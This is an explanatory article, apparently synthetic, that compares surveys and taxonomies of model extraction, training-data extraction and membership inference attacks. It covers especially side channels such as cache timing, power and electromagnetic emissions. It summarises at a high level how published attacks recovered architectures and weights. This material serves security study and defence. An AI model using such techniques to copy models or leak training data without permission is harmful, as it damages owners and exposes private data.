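# Surveys of model and training-data extraction attacks, and how they classify side channels

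## What the attacks take and how they reach it

An extraction attack copies a machine learning model, or recovers data used to train it, without the owner's permission. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which pass an input such as a photograph through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output such as a label. Some attackers only send inputs to a model and study the outputs. Others observe the computer that runs it, because every computation takes time, occupies memory, draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, any of which can reveal information about what the machine is processing. Most of the research dates from 2016 onward, and a growing number of surveys classify it, though not all in the same way. Comparing the surveys requires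 consistent terms for what an attacker can take and how the attacker reaches it.

### What there is to take

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks that measure power and electromagnetic emissions, lists three things an attacker may want from a neural network in use: its architecture, its parameters and its inputs. Attackers may also want the model's training data.

A network's architecture consists of the kinds of layers it has, how they connect, how many neurons each contains, and which activation function (a non-linear step after each weighted sum) they apply. Designing a good one takes expertise and many trials, and companies often keep their changes to standard designs secret. Attackers also use the architecture to extract the network's parameters, and in every such attack that Horváth and colleagues reviewed, they either recovered the architecture first or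 assumed that they knew it.

Parameters are the numbers, chiefly weights, that a network adjusts during training, and setting them accounts for much of the expense of building a model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Google model with 340 million parameters, for which each training run cost 61,000 dollars in hardware. Writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the hardware security researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than 100 million dollars. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on the design of extraction attacks, current legislation protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks can no longer defend it by legal means. An attacker can also examine stolen parameters at leisure to find inputs that the model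 misjudges.

Training data such as hospital records, shopping histories and copyrighted books may be confidential, costly to collect or owned by someone else. Models retain traces of their training data, and sometimes long passages, so a company that releases a model may reveal some of the data even if it withholds the dataset.

User inputs are the data people send to a finished model, such as a medical scan, a face in front of a security camera or a question to a chatbot. They are more the user's secret than the model owner's. An attacker who wants to get them from the hardware has to do so while the model is processing them. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) reported recovering an input from a single measurement of a small network's leakage, assuming the attacker already knew the network. A survey organised around model theft has no obvious category for this kind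 of result.

### Four kinds of attack

*Model extraction*, which many authors call model stealing, means obtaining a model's architecture, parameters or behaviour without permission. For example, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, sent 1,150 queries to a credit-data model on the commercial service BigML and built a copy that matched it on every input they tested. (They had trained the victim model themselves, in their own account.)

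*Training-data extraction* means making a model reveal examples from its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from only the book's first few words. This result was an exception, as most of the 14 language models they tested had not memorised most of the 200 books.

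*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information. If a model was trained on the records of people with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They also tested the attack on models that they had trained on retail purchases through Google's and Amazon's services. Their median accuracy was 94% on Google's and 74% on Amazon's.

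*Model inversion* means reconstructing features of training data from a model's outputs or parameters. For example, an attacker might search for the image that a face-recognition model most confidently labels with one person's name, and end up with a likeness of that person.

The last definition, model inversion, is the least settled. Shokri and colleagues insisted that it produces only features typical of a class, not an actual member of the training set. Yet Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a paper on recovering training images, count the original model inversion attack as the first attempt at data reconstruction, though they note that other researchers raise the same objection. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the term to individual samples, whole classes and entire distributions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) uses it as another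 name for attribute inference, which is guessing one sensitive fact about a person from the model's output and the rest of the person's record. Membership inference and reconstruction are more clearly distinct. Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem, because the attacker already has the record and wants to know whether it was in the training set, and reconstruction a search problem, because the attacker has to find the record.

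### Routes of access

In security research, a *threat model* is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For extraction attacks, much of this description concerns the attacker's access.

The least demanding attacks, called *query-based attacks*, use only the API (application programming interface) through which customers' software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. The 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues is the usual starting point for work on these attacks. The services they examined returned a confidence value with each answer, such as "87% likely to be fraud". For a simple model like logistic regression, each confidence value gives an equation in the unknown parameters, and enough equations determine them all. Withholding the confidence values did not stop the attacks, but they then needed up to a hundred times as many queries. The USENIX Security Symposium,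 a major computer security conference, gave the paper its Test of Time Award in August 2026. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, co-author Ristenpart says that the problem remains a key challenge for today's proprietary AI systems.

All the other routes depend on the machine. A *side channel* is an unintended signal from running a computation, such as its duration, memory use, power draw or emissions. When code on the same computer can read the signal, or when the attacker can pick it up over a network, it is a *software-observed side channel*. Cloud computing creates the opportunity, since customers who do not know each other may run programs on the same processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) exploits the fact that a network's architecture determines how many matrix multiplications it performs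 and how large the matrices are. From cache activity alone, the researchers cut the possible architectures of one image-recognition network from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16. They recovered the plan of the network in this way, and not its weights. (Some authors would call this a software attack, a phrase that others apply to queries through an API.)

A *physical side channel*, chiefly power draw or electromagnetic emission, requires instruments at or near the device. The usual starting point is *CSI NN* (2019), in which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues measured the timing and electromagnetic emissions of small networks on microcontrollers, the modest processors inside wearables and surveillance cameras. From these measurements they recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. Their attacker was passive, knew some of the inputs and needed no training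 data. Rakin, on Computer Architecture Today, considers physical side channels the dominant threat for devices in the field and shared-machine channels the popular choice in the cloud. Rakin adds that no existing side channel recovers parameters predictably at the scale of a large language model.

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the data it processes. The chip represents data as ones and zeros by switching transistors, and each switch moves charge, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. Different data cause different patterns of switching, so multiplying an input by one weight draws very slightly different power from multiplying it by another. Cryptographers studied such leaks long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that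 the time a device takes to perform a secret-key operation depends on the key, and that enough timings can reveal the whole key. Three years later, *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, showed that power measurements can also reveal keys. The effect of a single bit in their measurements was several times smaller than the ordinary variation around it, but averaging many recordings removes variation unrelated to the secret and leaves the secret's effect. They reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. They also mentioned TEMPEST, an older, classified US government programme to stop sensitive information from escaping through electromagnetic emissions. The later work on neural networks tries to recover weights instead of a key.

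The remaining route is *fault injection*, in which the attacker deliberately causes hardware errors and learns from their effects. Horváth and colleagues separate it from side-channel analysis because a side-channel attacker observes the device without interfering with its operation. The two can need similar access to the hardware, which is one reason surveys do not always keep them apart.

### How good is the copy?

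An attacker's copy of a model may work well but still often give different answers from the original. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose that the original is a spam filter, and that someone tests it and a copy on ten messages.

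| Message | Correct answer | Original | Copy | Do original and copy agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | genuine | no |
| 2 | spam | spam | spam | yes |
| 3 | spam | spam | spam | yes |
| 4 | spam | spam | spam | yes |
| 5 | spam | genuine | spam | no |
| 6 | genuine | genuine | spam | no |
| 7 | genuine | genuine | genuine | yes |
| 8 | genuine | genuine | genuine | yes |
| 9 | genuine | genuine | genuine | yes |
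| 10 | genuine | spam | genuine | no |

The original is wrong about messages 5 and 10, and the copy about messages 1 and 6, so each has an accuracy of 80%. They agree on only six messages, so the copy's fidelity is 60%. This is the lowest possible, because two filters with two mistakes each can disagree on at most four messages. A copy that repeated the original's mistakes would have 100% fidelity at the same 80% accuracy. A copy that made no mistakes would have only 80% fidelity, so a more accurate copy can match the original less closely.

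Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues contrast theft, where the attacker wants a useful model without paying for it, with reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to attack the original. The copy in the table would satisfy a thief but not a spammer, because the original would block message 1, which gets past the copy.

Functional equivalence, at the far end of the scale, means that the copy and the original give the same output for every possible input. Their parameters can still differ. For example, doubling the weights going into a common type of neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no one who sees only the outputs can tell the two versions apart.

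Fidelity figures are easy to misread, partly because the measure has several names. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) found researchers calling it agreement, similarity and approximation accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues called it extraction accuracy, which is easy to mistake for accuracy in the sense above. The result also depends on the test inputs, since a copy may match the original closely on typical data but less well elsewhere. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) examined many possible copies of the same models, for tabular, medical-imaging and language tasks, and found that copies with similar fidelity could differ markedly in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups of people.

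### Surveys, taxonomies and SoKs

No single experiment covers the field's many assets, routes and measures, so surveys collect the published work and describe it in common terms. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered more than 100 papers on model extraction and defences against it, made the reported results comparable and compiled a table of synonyms. They excluded papers that only apply a known attack as a step towards something else. Such choices affect any count of the research on a topic.

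An SoK ("systematization of knowledge") is a security paper that organises and assesses earlier work, often with new tests. Wen and colleagues proposed a formal definition of data reconstruction and evaluated ten existing attacks using the same measures. Horváth and colleagues used simulations to check published methods of recovering weights from power consumption and emissions, and concluded that they are inefficient because errors in one layer spread to others.

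Both kinds of paper usually contain a taxonomy, a set of categories with a rule for placing each attack in one of them. Jagielski and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. In their table, they list the side-channel attack of Batina and colleagues among the query-based ones, with "power side channel" in the column for what a query returns. Horváth and colleagues sort the same line of work by what the attacker recovers, what the attacker must know beforehand and what hardware the network runs on. Oliynyk and colleagues group hardware and software side channels together, and acknowledge that the group is rather mixed.

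## General surveys of model extraction, where side channels are one branch

A general survey of model extraction covers every way of copying a model and treats side channels as one branch among several. This scope makes sense because the owner loses the same secret whether a rival gets it through the API or from a probe beside the chip, and because some attackers combine routes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack that used timing to estimate how many layers a network had. Choosing among the candidate architectures required some of the original training data, so the attacker first had to carry out membership inference. In another attack, researchers read a network's architecture from its electromagnetic emissions and then trained a copy on the network's answers. A survey limited to either queries or hardware leakage would cover only half of that attack.

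Few general surveys of model extraction existed before 2023. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, most surveys of machine learning security mentioned extraction only briefly and concentrated on evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it) and poisoning (tampering with the training data). A survey of extraction has room to compare the different methods, but it groups side channels together mainly because none of them is a query. What a reader can learn about them depends on the properties the survey uses to classify attacks.

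### Sorting by the attacker's goal

Jagielski and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020, sorted attacks by what the attacker wants from the copy. They turned accuracy and fidelity from measures into goals. Write O(x) for the original model's answer to an input x, and Ô(x) for the copy's answer. From hardest to easiest, the goals are:

- *Functionally equivalent extraction*: Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.
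- *Fidelity extraction*: for inputs drawn from some chosen distribution, the attacker maximises the probability that Ô(x) and O(x) are the same label.
- *Task accuracy extraction*: the attacker maximises the probability that Ô(x) = y, where y is the correct answer.

They also mention exact extraction, in which the copy has the same architecture and weights as the original, but dismiss it because networks that behave identically cannot be told apart by their outputs. That argument holds only for an attacker who sees nothing but outputs. An attacker who observes the machine running the model has other evidence, so the top of the scale assumes an attacker who can only query the model.

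The right distribution depends on the attacker's plans. An attacker looking for inputs that fool the original model cares about slightly altered data, while one planning membership inference cares about natural data, including unusual records. Jagielski and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by training models repeatedly on the same small pictures of clothing, varying the random starting weights and the order of examples. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool a model, and 60.2% of random inputs.

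The same experiment shows a limit on what an attacker can achieve by training a copy. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a cleverhans blog post about the work, describes giving the attacker perfect knowledge of the owner's training process and running that process twice. Even when both runs used the same starting weights and order of examples, leaving only small variations in the GPU's computations, the resulting models agreed on at most 93.7% of the test images. An attacker who wants functional equivalence therefore has to work out the weights directly.

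Direct recovery by queries also has limits. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if each input value can take p levels, extracting some two-layer networks with a width of 3k neurons requires on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries. Such a network can output zero for all but one in p<sup>k</sup> of the possible inputs, and the attacker has to find one of those exceptions to learn anything more. For an image with 256 levels per pixel and a network 12 neurons wide (k = 4), p<sup>k</sup> is about 4.3 billion.

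The proof assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The classification therefore treats side channels as an exception to the theorem, and the researchers cite the side-channel attack by Batina and colleagues as an example of what becomes practical without that assumption. A device multiplies its inputs by the weights even when the final output is zero, so its emissions can still depend on the weights.

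Side channels fit awkwardly into the table's query-output column. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access to a model, from the most likely label alone to the raw scores for every label. All five describe what an API returns, but the column also includes "power side channel", which is a kind of physical measurement. The entry is also slightly wrong, since Batina and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions. Elsewhere in the paper, Jagielski and colleagues call this a much more powerful threat model than that of any other extraction paper, but the table doesn't show that this attacker needed the device while another needed a customer account.

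Sorting attacks by goal shows what a copy would be good for. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a paper on recovering networks by queries, still uses the same three goals to introduce its subject. The scheme's weakness is that all three goals refer to the copy's answers. Many side-channel attacks recover only an architecture, so the attacker has no working copy yet and no Ô(x) to compare.

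The other early overview, *Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses on Cloud-Based Machine Learning Models* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), is much shorter, at seven pages in *IEEE Communications Magazine*. Oliynyk and colleagues report that it covers six attacks and six defences and sorts them by characteristics such as whether they apply to deep neural networks. They consider this too small a part of the literature to support a general taxonomy. Because the overview covers only cloud-based models, it also leaves out the devices in homes, cars and factories where an attacker can most easily get near the hardware.

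### Sorting by what is stolen and what the attacker does

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, subtitled *A Survey on Stealing Machine Learning Models and Defences*, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in July 2023. It draws on more than 100 papers about attacks and defences, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had fitted nine earlier papers into their scheme.

Oliynyk and colleagues included a paper if it proposed an attack or a defence, or if it evaluated or compared earlier schemes. They accepted preprints as well as peer-reviewed work. When two papers had nearly the same content, they kept the more comprehensive or the peer-reviewed one. The earliest paper dates from 2005, but most of the literature appeared from 2016 onward.

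Oliynyk and colleagues list reconnaissance among the attacker's motives, but their survey probably understates how often researchers study extraction for that purpose. They excluded papers that only apply a known attack, and those papers often copy a model in order to fool the original.

The taxonomy by Oliynyk and colleagues first separates attacks that steal exact properties of a model from attacks that steal its approximate behaviour. The exact properties are the architecture, the learned parameters and the training hyperparameters, which are settings for the training process such as the number of examples the model handles at a time. An attacker stealing approximate behaviour may want a copy that performs the task as well as the original, or one that makes the same predictions, mistakes included. These two goals generalise the accuracy and fidelity of the earlier scheme. The taxonomy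 divides the second goal again by whether the attacker needs the predictions to match on real data or on data crafted to fool the model.

The survey classified each paper by what its researchers measured. If they reported accuracy, the survey took the goal to be the same level of effectiveness as the original model. If they reported either fidelity or how many inputs that fool the copy also fool the original, it took the goal to be consistent predictions. Papers with both kinds of measurement went into both categories. This rule is workable, but the resulting category reflects the researchers' choice of measure as much as any attacker's aim.

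Oliynyk and colleagues describe attackers by their knowledge, actions and resources, and distinguish query-based from side-channel attacks by actions alone. An attack is query-based if queries are its only source of information. It is a side-channel attack if the attacker uses hardware or software access to the computer running the model to exploit leakage from it, even if the attacker also sends queries. Prior knowledge doesn't affect the classification, so someone who already knows the architecture but only sends queries is still carrying out a query-based attack.

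This rule is clearer than a column for query outputs, and because the survey keeps it apart from the question of what the attacker steals, a reader can combine the two:

| What the attacker steals | By queries alone | By side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Training hyperparameters | Two methods | None listed |
| Architecture | Two methods | Timing, cache, memory, data bus, electromagnetic emission, power |
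| Learned parameters | Four methods | Memory, data bus, electromagnetic emission, power |
| Behaviour | Training a substitute model | None listed |

Query-based and side-channel attacks largely complement each other. Attackers can copy a model's behaviour without access to the machine by sending it inputs and training a substitute on the answers. Architecture is difficult to get this way. In the best-known attempt, researchers trained 10,000 networks of different designs, which took 40 days on a graphics processor, and then trained another model to guess a network's design from its answers. It guessed 80.1% of the settings correctly on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. Oliynyk and colleagues call this the only query-based attack that reveals architecture, although their table lists one more. Side-channel attackers, by contrast, have targeted architecture more often than anything else.

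For learned parameters, the comparison depends on the model. Attackers who know the structure of a simple model can recover its parameters exactly with one to four queries per parameter. The direct attack by Jagielski and colleagues took about 12 queries per parameter on networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, but worked only on two-layer networks and assumed very precise outputs. They acknowledged that the side-channel attack by Batina and colleagues could extract networks of essentially any depth.

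The vast majority of the papers counted in the survey train a substitute model, the attack in the bottom row of the table, and the imbalance has continued. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, the largest single group is attacks that train a substitute to copy the behaviour of image classifiers, with more than 40 works.

### Inside the side-channel branch

Oliynyk and colleagues divide side-channel attacks by whether the attacker has software or hardware access. Within each class, they list the channel, the target, and whether the attack fully or partly achieved its goal.

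Software access means cache and timing channels. The survey's table lists five such studies, all of which recovered only the architecture. In one, the attackers identified two well-known image networks from a list of 13 candidates. Oliynyk and colleagues count *Cache Telepathy* as a partial success because it narrowed the possibilities without settling on one, and a later cache attack as a full success because it reconstructed the exact architecture. They conclude that these channels reveal the type of operations a computer performs and cannot give the attacker more than the architecture.

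Hardware access, they write, "opens a door for more advanced attacks". Several of the 14 studies in this class recovered parameters. One group extracted them from a specialised chip through its electromagnetic emissions, even though the chip's designers had encrypted them. Another observed unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor, and obtained a network with the same architecture and parameters as the original. Researchers who adapted the method of Batina and colleagues to decision trees, simpler models that sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no conditions, also recovered the architecture and parameters in full.

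The grades sometimes conflict with earlier assessments. The side-channel attack by Batina and colleagues receives full marks for architecture but only partial marks for parameters. Jagielski and colleagues had listed the same attack as functionally equivalent, which by their definition means perfect fidelity on all inputs. Yet they also claimed that their query-based attack achieved higher fidelity than the side-channel attack on two-layer networks. That claim is easier to reconcile with the partial grade, since nothing can exceed perfect fidelity.

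Oliynyk and colleagues call side-channel attacks "a rather inhomogeneous group" because they exploit hardware or software side channels, often several types at once. They still count the group as one category when they tally papers by type, and their later division by access only partly separates the different kinds of attack.

They describe hardware side channels as unintentional physical leakage, such as reaction time, power consumption or electromagnetic emission. They also include attacks on memory shared by programs on one computer, and an attack that deliberately causes faults. One of the power attacks targeted a chip shared by several remote customers, so "hardware access" does not always mean that the attacker has to be near the device.

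Some of the side-channel results the survey describes do not fit its taxonomy. One group used the running time of a graphics processor to predict a model's answers. This leaks the user's information but does not copy the model, and the study does not appear in the survey's table. Two other groups used power or electromagnetic measurements to help train a substitute model, at least partly to copy the original's behaviour, but the table lists only architecture and parameters as goals for side-channel attacks.

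The biggest gap in the survey's coverage of side-channel attacks is in measurement. For query-based attacks, the survey gives two tables with the size of the original model, the number of queries, and the accuracy or fidelity of the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues complain that even these figures are hard to compare, since researchers report success in different ways and often omit the size of the model. For side-channel attacks, the survey gives only the mark for full or partial success, so a reader cannot learn how many measurements an attack required or how often the copy agreed with the original.

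A study by Li and Merkel shows what a common measure can add. They trained two substitute models, one with information about power consumption and one without. The power information brought the substitute's weights closer to the original's but did not increase the share of inputs that fooled both models. An attacker interested in reconnaissance would therefore have gained little from the extra access, but a reader could not tell this from a mark for partial recovery of parameters.

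### Sorting by information channel

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks mainly by channel. Its five categories are query-based attacks, data-driven attacks, side-channel attacks, gradient-based attacks, and attacks for particular kinds of data (text, images and graphs). (A gradient records how a model's error changes as its parameters or inputs change, and participants in some forms of joint training exchange gradients.) The order is meant to run from explicit to implicit channels. An attacker begins with queries, turns to data when access to the API becomes restricted, and then to side channels when both queries and data are scarce.

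This classification usefully places side channels on the same level as queries, as a separate source of information. Its other categories are much less clearly separated. Zhao and colleagues define a data-driven attack as one in which the attacker "systematically queries a target model" with selected or generated data, so it also uses the query channel. Half of the gradient-based category consists of attacks that estimate gradients by sending slightly altered queries. The last category is defined by what the model processes rather than by a channel.

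As a result, the same attack can appear in several categories. MAZE, which copies a model by querying it with artificial data, is listed under query-based, data-driven and gradient-based attacks. Under the rule that Oliynyk and colleagues use, it would belong to only one category, because the attacker only sends queries. The gradient-based category also includes some attacks that reconstruct training data, so Zhao and colleagues use "model extraction" more broadly than most researchers do.

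It is also doubtful that side channels are a last resort. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a side-channel attacker may use queries as well. Whether a side channel is available depends on the attacker's access to the machine, not on how many queries remain.

Zhao and colleagues divide side-channel attacks into software and hardware attacks. Software attacks observe the cache, memory access or running time. Hardware attacks are split into power and electromagnetic analysis and "invasive" attacks, which include fault injection and, confusingly, some further attacks on memory access.

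Zhao and colleagues are more helpful than Oliynyk and colleagues on what each route requires. Cache attacks require local access to the system. Timing attacks apply more widely but suffer from noise when a system is spread over many machines. Power and electromagnetic analysis usually requires the attacker to be close to the device, and invasive attacks require direct access and may damage it. These descriptions separate remote attackers from nearby ones better than the terms "software access" and "hardware access" do. However, Zhao and colleagues give no figures for these requirements and do not grade the individual attacks.

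### One formula for two kinds of side channel

Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for each kind. Let M be the original model and M′ a candidate copy, and let D measure how different two sets of observations are. For software side channels, the attacker looks for

M′ = arg min E<sub>x</sub>[ D( S(M(x)), S(M′(x)) ) ]

Here S stands for the observable side-channel information, E<sub>x</sub> is an average over inputs x, and "arg min" means the candidate that makes this average as small as possible. In words, the attacker chooses the candidate whose leakage most resembles that of the original. For hardware side channels, the formula is

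M′ = arg min E<sub>x</sub>[ D( H(M(x)), H(M′(x)) ) ]

where H stands for physical measurements. The two have exactly the same form, and only the letter has changed. The formulas do not define the distinction between software and hardware, which rests entirely on the text around them.

The formulas don't specify what S and H contain, which determines whether the best match is a copy of the design or of the whole model. Suppose that one tiny network multiplies its input by 3 and another multiplies it by 5. Each performs one multiplication, so if S records only the number and size of the operations, the two networks look the same and D is zero. Either then counts as a perfect copy of the other, although they give different answers. Software-observed side channels often have this limitation, as in *Cache Telepathy*. If H records power, which also depends on the data, the two networks may look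 different, and an attacker might be able to tell their weights apart.

The formulas also describe only one style of attack, in which the attacker compares the leakage of candidate models with that of the original. Oliynyk and colleagues explain side-channel attacks in general this way, and the description fits the attack that chose among 13 architectures. It assumes that the attacker can run the candidates on a similar machine or predict what they would leak there. It does not fit fault injection, which Zhao and colleagues place under the second formula, because the attacker changes the computation instead of only observing it.

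### How the surveys compare themselves

To show what is new in their work, Zhao and colleagues compare it with ten earlier surveys in a table with nine columns. The columns are:

- a literature review that starts from general machine learning
- a taxonomy of attacks and defences
- analysis across computing environments
- coverage of several kinds of data
- evaluation protocols
- real-world applications
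- limitations and challenges
- future research
- an online resource that the researchers keep up to date

The table has no column for side channels, so it doesn't show which surveys cover cache, power or electromagnetic attacks, even though Zhao and colleagues treat side channels as one of five main categories.

The comparison table has other weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues give their own survey a tick in all nine columns. Four of the columns, from evaluation protocols to future research, have a tick for every survey, so they don't help to distinguish between them. The choice of surveys is a bigger problem. Of the ten others in the table, six cover privacy or security in machine learning generally, and four cover models that process graphs. The table omits the two earlier surveys devoted to model extraction that Zhao and colleagues discuss, by Oliynyk and colleagues and by Genç, Özuysal and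 Tomur, both from 2023.

Zhao and colleagues object that those two surveys mainly catalogue attacks, without enough on comparative effectiveness or a framework that links attacks to defences. This is hardly fair to Oliynyk and colleagues, who compare dozens of query-based attacks by effectiveness and efficiency and classify defences at length. The objection is stronger for side channels, for which Oliynyk and colleagues give no comparable figures, though Zhao and colleagues give none either.

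*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025), by the same team earlier in the year, instead organizes model extraction by where the model runs. This can be in the cloud, on edge devices (computers near the source of the data, such as cameras and sensors), or in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without pooling their data. The survey associates the cloud with API queries and edge devices with hardware threats such as power analysis.

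This arrangement may be the most convenient for someone deciding how to deploy a model, because the deployment is usually known before the attacker is. But a reader who takes "cloud" to mean "queries only" would overlook cache attacks, which also threaten models in the cloud, and the power attack on a shared chip in Oliynyk and colleagues' survey, which did not require physical access to the device.

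### Four attacks in three classifications

Classifying the same four attacks under each scheme, as below, shows the practical effect of these choices most clearly. Two of the four are query-based: the 2016 attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, and Knockoff Nets, a 2019 attack that copies image classifiers by training a substitute on their outputs. The other two are the cache attack *Cache Telepathy* and the electromagnetic attack of Batina and colleagues.

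| Attack | Jagielski and colleagues | Oliynyk and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | All three goals, depending on the model | Query-based; parameters and consistent predictions | Query-based |
| Knockoff Nets | Task accuracy | Query-based; same level of effectiveness | Query-based and data-driven |
| *Cache Telepathy* | Not listed | Software access; architecture, partial | Software side channel |
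| Batina and colleagues | Functionally equivalent | Hardware access; architecture, full, and parameters, partial | Hardware side channel |

Only Oliynyk and colleagues record both the route and the result of an attack, so only their classification shows that the cache attack and the electromagnetic attack recovered different things. Jagielski and colleagues put the electromagnetic attack in the same category as attacks on simple models through an ordinary API. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two side-channel attacks by how the attacker observed the machine, so a reader has to go to the original papers to learn that only one attack recovered weights.

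## Surveys devoted to power, electromagnetic and other hardware leakage

General surveys of model extraction report that researchers read a secret from a chip, and sometimes how much of it they recovered, but rarely the conditions of the attack. A smaller group of surveys covers only hardware leakage, and so has room to describe what the attacker already knew, which chip ran the network and how much of the secret the attack recovered. These surveys define hardware leakage differently, so two of them can have very few papers in common.

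### The case for separate treatment

A physical attack can come from anyone who gets close enough to the device. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who can reach a portable ultrasound machine, and warn that protections designed against attacks on software may not stop such a person.

Model parameters also differ from the cryptographic keys that side-channel researchers are used to. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that a key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a neural network may have billions of parameters, which can leak differently from layer to layer. An attacker who recovers a 16-byte key has the whole secret, but most of the parameter attacks that Horváth and colleagues reviewed stopped at about nine weights, a tiny part of such a network. Those weights made up a single 3 × 3 kernel, a small grid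 that a network slides across an image.

Horváth and colleagues criticise broader surveys for discussing physical attacks only at a high level and passing over their limitations. This is a fair criticism of Oliynyk and colleagues, who give no figures for side-channel attacks, but less fair of another survey on the same list, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021). That survey discusses the limitations of each attack and includes a column for them in its main table.

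### Where the surveys draw the line

Méndez Real and Salvador cover passive attacks that use power or electromagnetic emissions against neural networks on microcontrollers and FPGAs (chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture). They leave out cache attacks and fault injection. Their most useful idea is to classify attacks by signal and, separately, by the access needed to read it, because an attacker may read power with an instrument beside the device or with code running on the same chip.

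They therefore include attacks on FPGAs that several customers share. In one, a customer's circuit sensed voltage changes caused by a neighbour's circuit and recovered the rough shape of the image that the neighbour's network was processing. The attacker didn't need physical access to the chip, so this is a software-observed side channel even though the signal is power. The attack worked only when the attacker's circuit was right beside the victim's and the victim processed the same image many times. Méndez Real and Salvador doubt that such repetition is realistic.

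*A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2022), a four-page conference paper, covers shared caches and memory traffic as well as physical measurement. Mohammadi and colleagues do the same at greater length, and their taxonomy includes active attacks such as fault injection. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) covers only power, but for four kinds of target, including machine learning. Horváth and colleagues include only passive attacks that require proximity to the device, which excludes power readings taken by software. All five surveys also review defences, such as masking.

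| Survey | Leakage covered | Targets | First sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méndez Real and Salvador | Power and electromagnetic emission, including power read remotely | Neural networks on microcontrollers and FPGAs | What the attacker wants |
| Liu and colleagues | Shared processor resources, memory traffic, physical measurement | Neural networks on general and specialised chips | Where the leak arises |
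| Horváth and colleagues | Timing, power and electromagnetic emission, measured near the device | Neural networks on processors, graphics processors and FPGAs | What the attacker wants |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Cache, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic emission, context switching | Deep learning on all common kinds of chip | Where the leak arises |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | Power, however the attacker reads it | Cryptography, user behaviour, program instructions, machine learning | Application under attack |

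Because of these boundaries, the two surveys cover mostly different research. Horváth and colleagues classify 27 papers on neural networks, and Sanjaya and colleagues list 15. Only three papers appear in both tables, although the second survey came out just 16 months after the first. Sanjaya and colleagues omit the electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues because they cover only power. Horváth and colleagues omit ten of the 15 papers in Sanjaya's list because the attacker in those papers measured power through software or through a shared chip.

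In a sixth survey, limited to attacks on hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) call earlier treatment from the hardware perspective "far from adequate". They organise attacks by type of chip, with subdivisions by criteria such as how much the chip does in parallel and whether the attacker recovers the model exactly or approximately. They place side channels alongside fault injection and scan-chain attacks, the last of which misuse circuitry that manufacturers include for testing chips.

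### Sorting by where the leak arises

Liu and colleagues divide side channels into three classes. The first covers leaks that arise because programs share parts of a processor, such as its cache. The second is traffic between a chip and its external memory, where an attacker may see which addresses the chip uses even if the contents are encrypted. The third is physical measurement of timing, power and electromagnetic emission.

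The classes help an engineer find the component responsible for a leak, but they give little indication of how close the attacker has to be. Liu and colleagues place observing memory traffic outside the physical class, though they explain that it can involve physical probing. Their physical class includes a timing attack in which the attacker only sends queries and measures how long the answers take.

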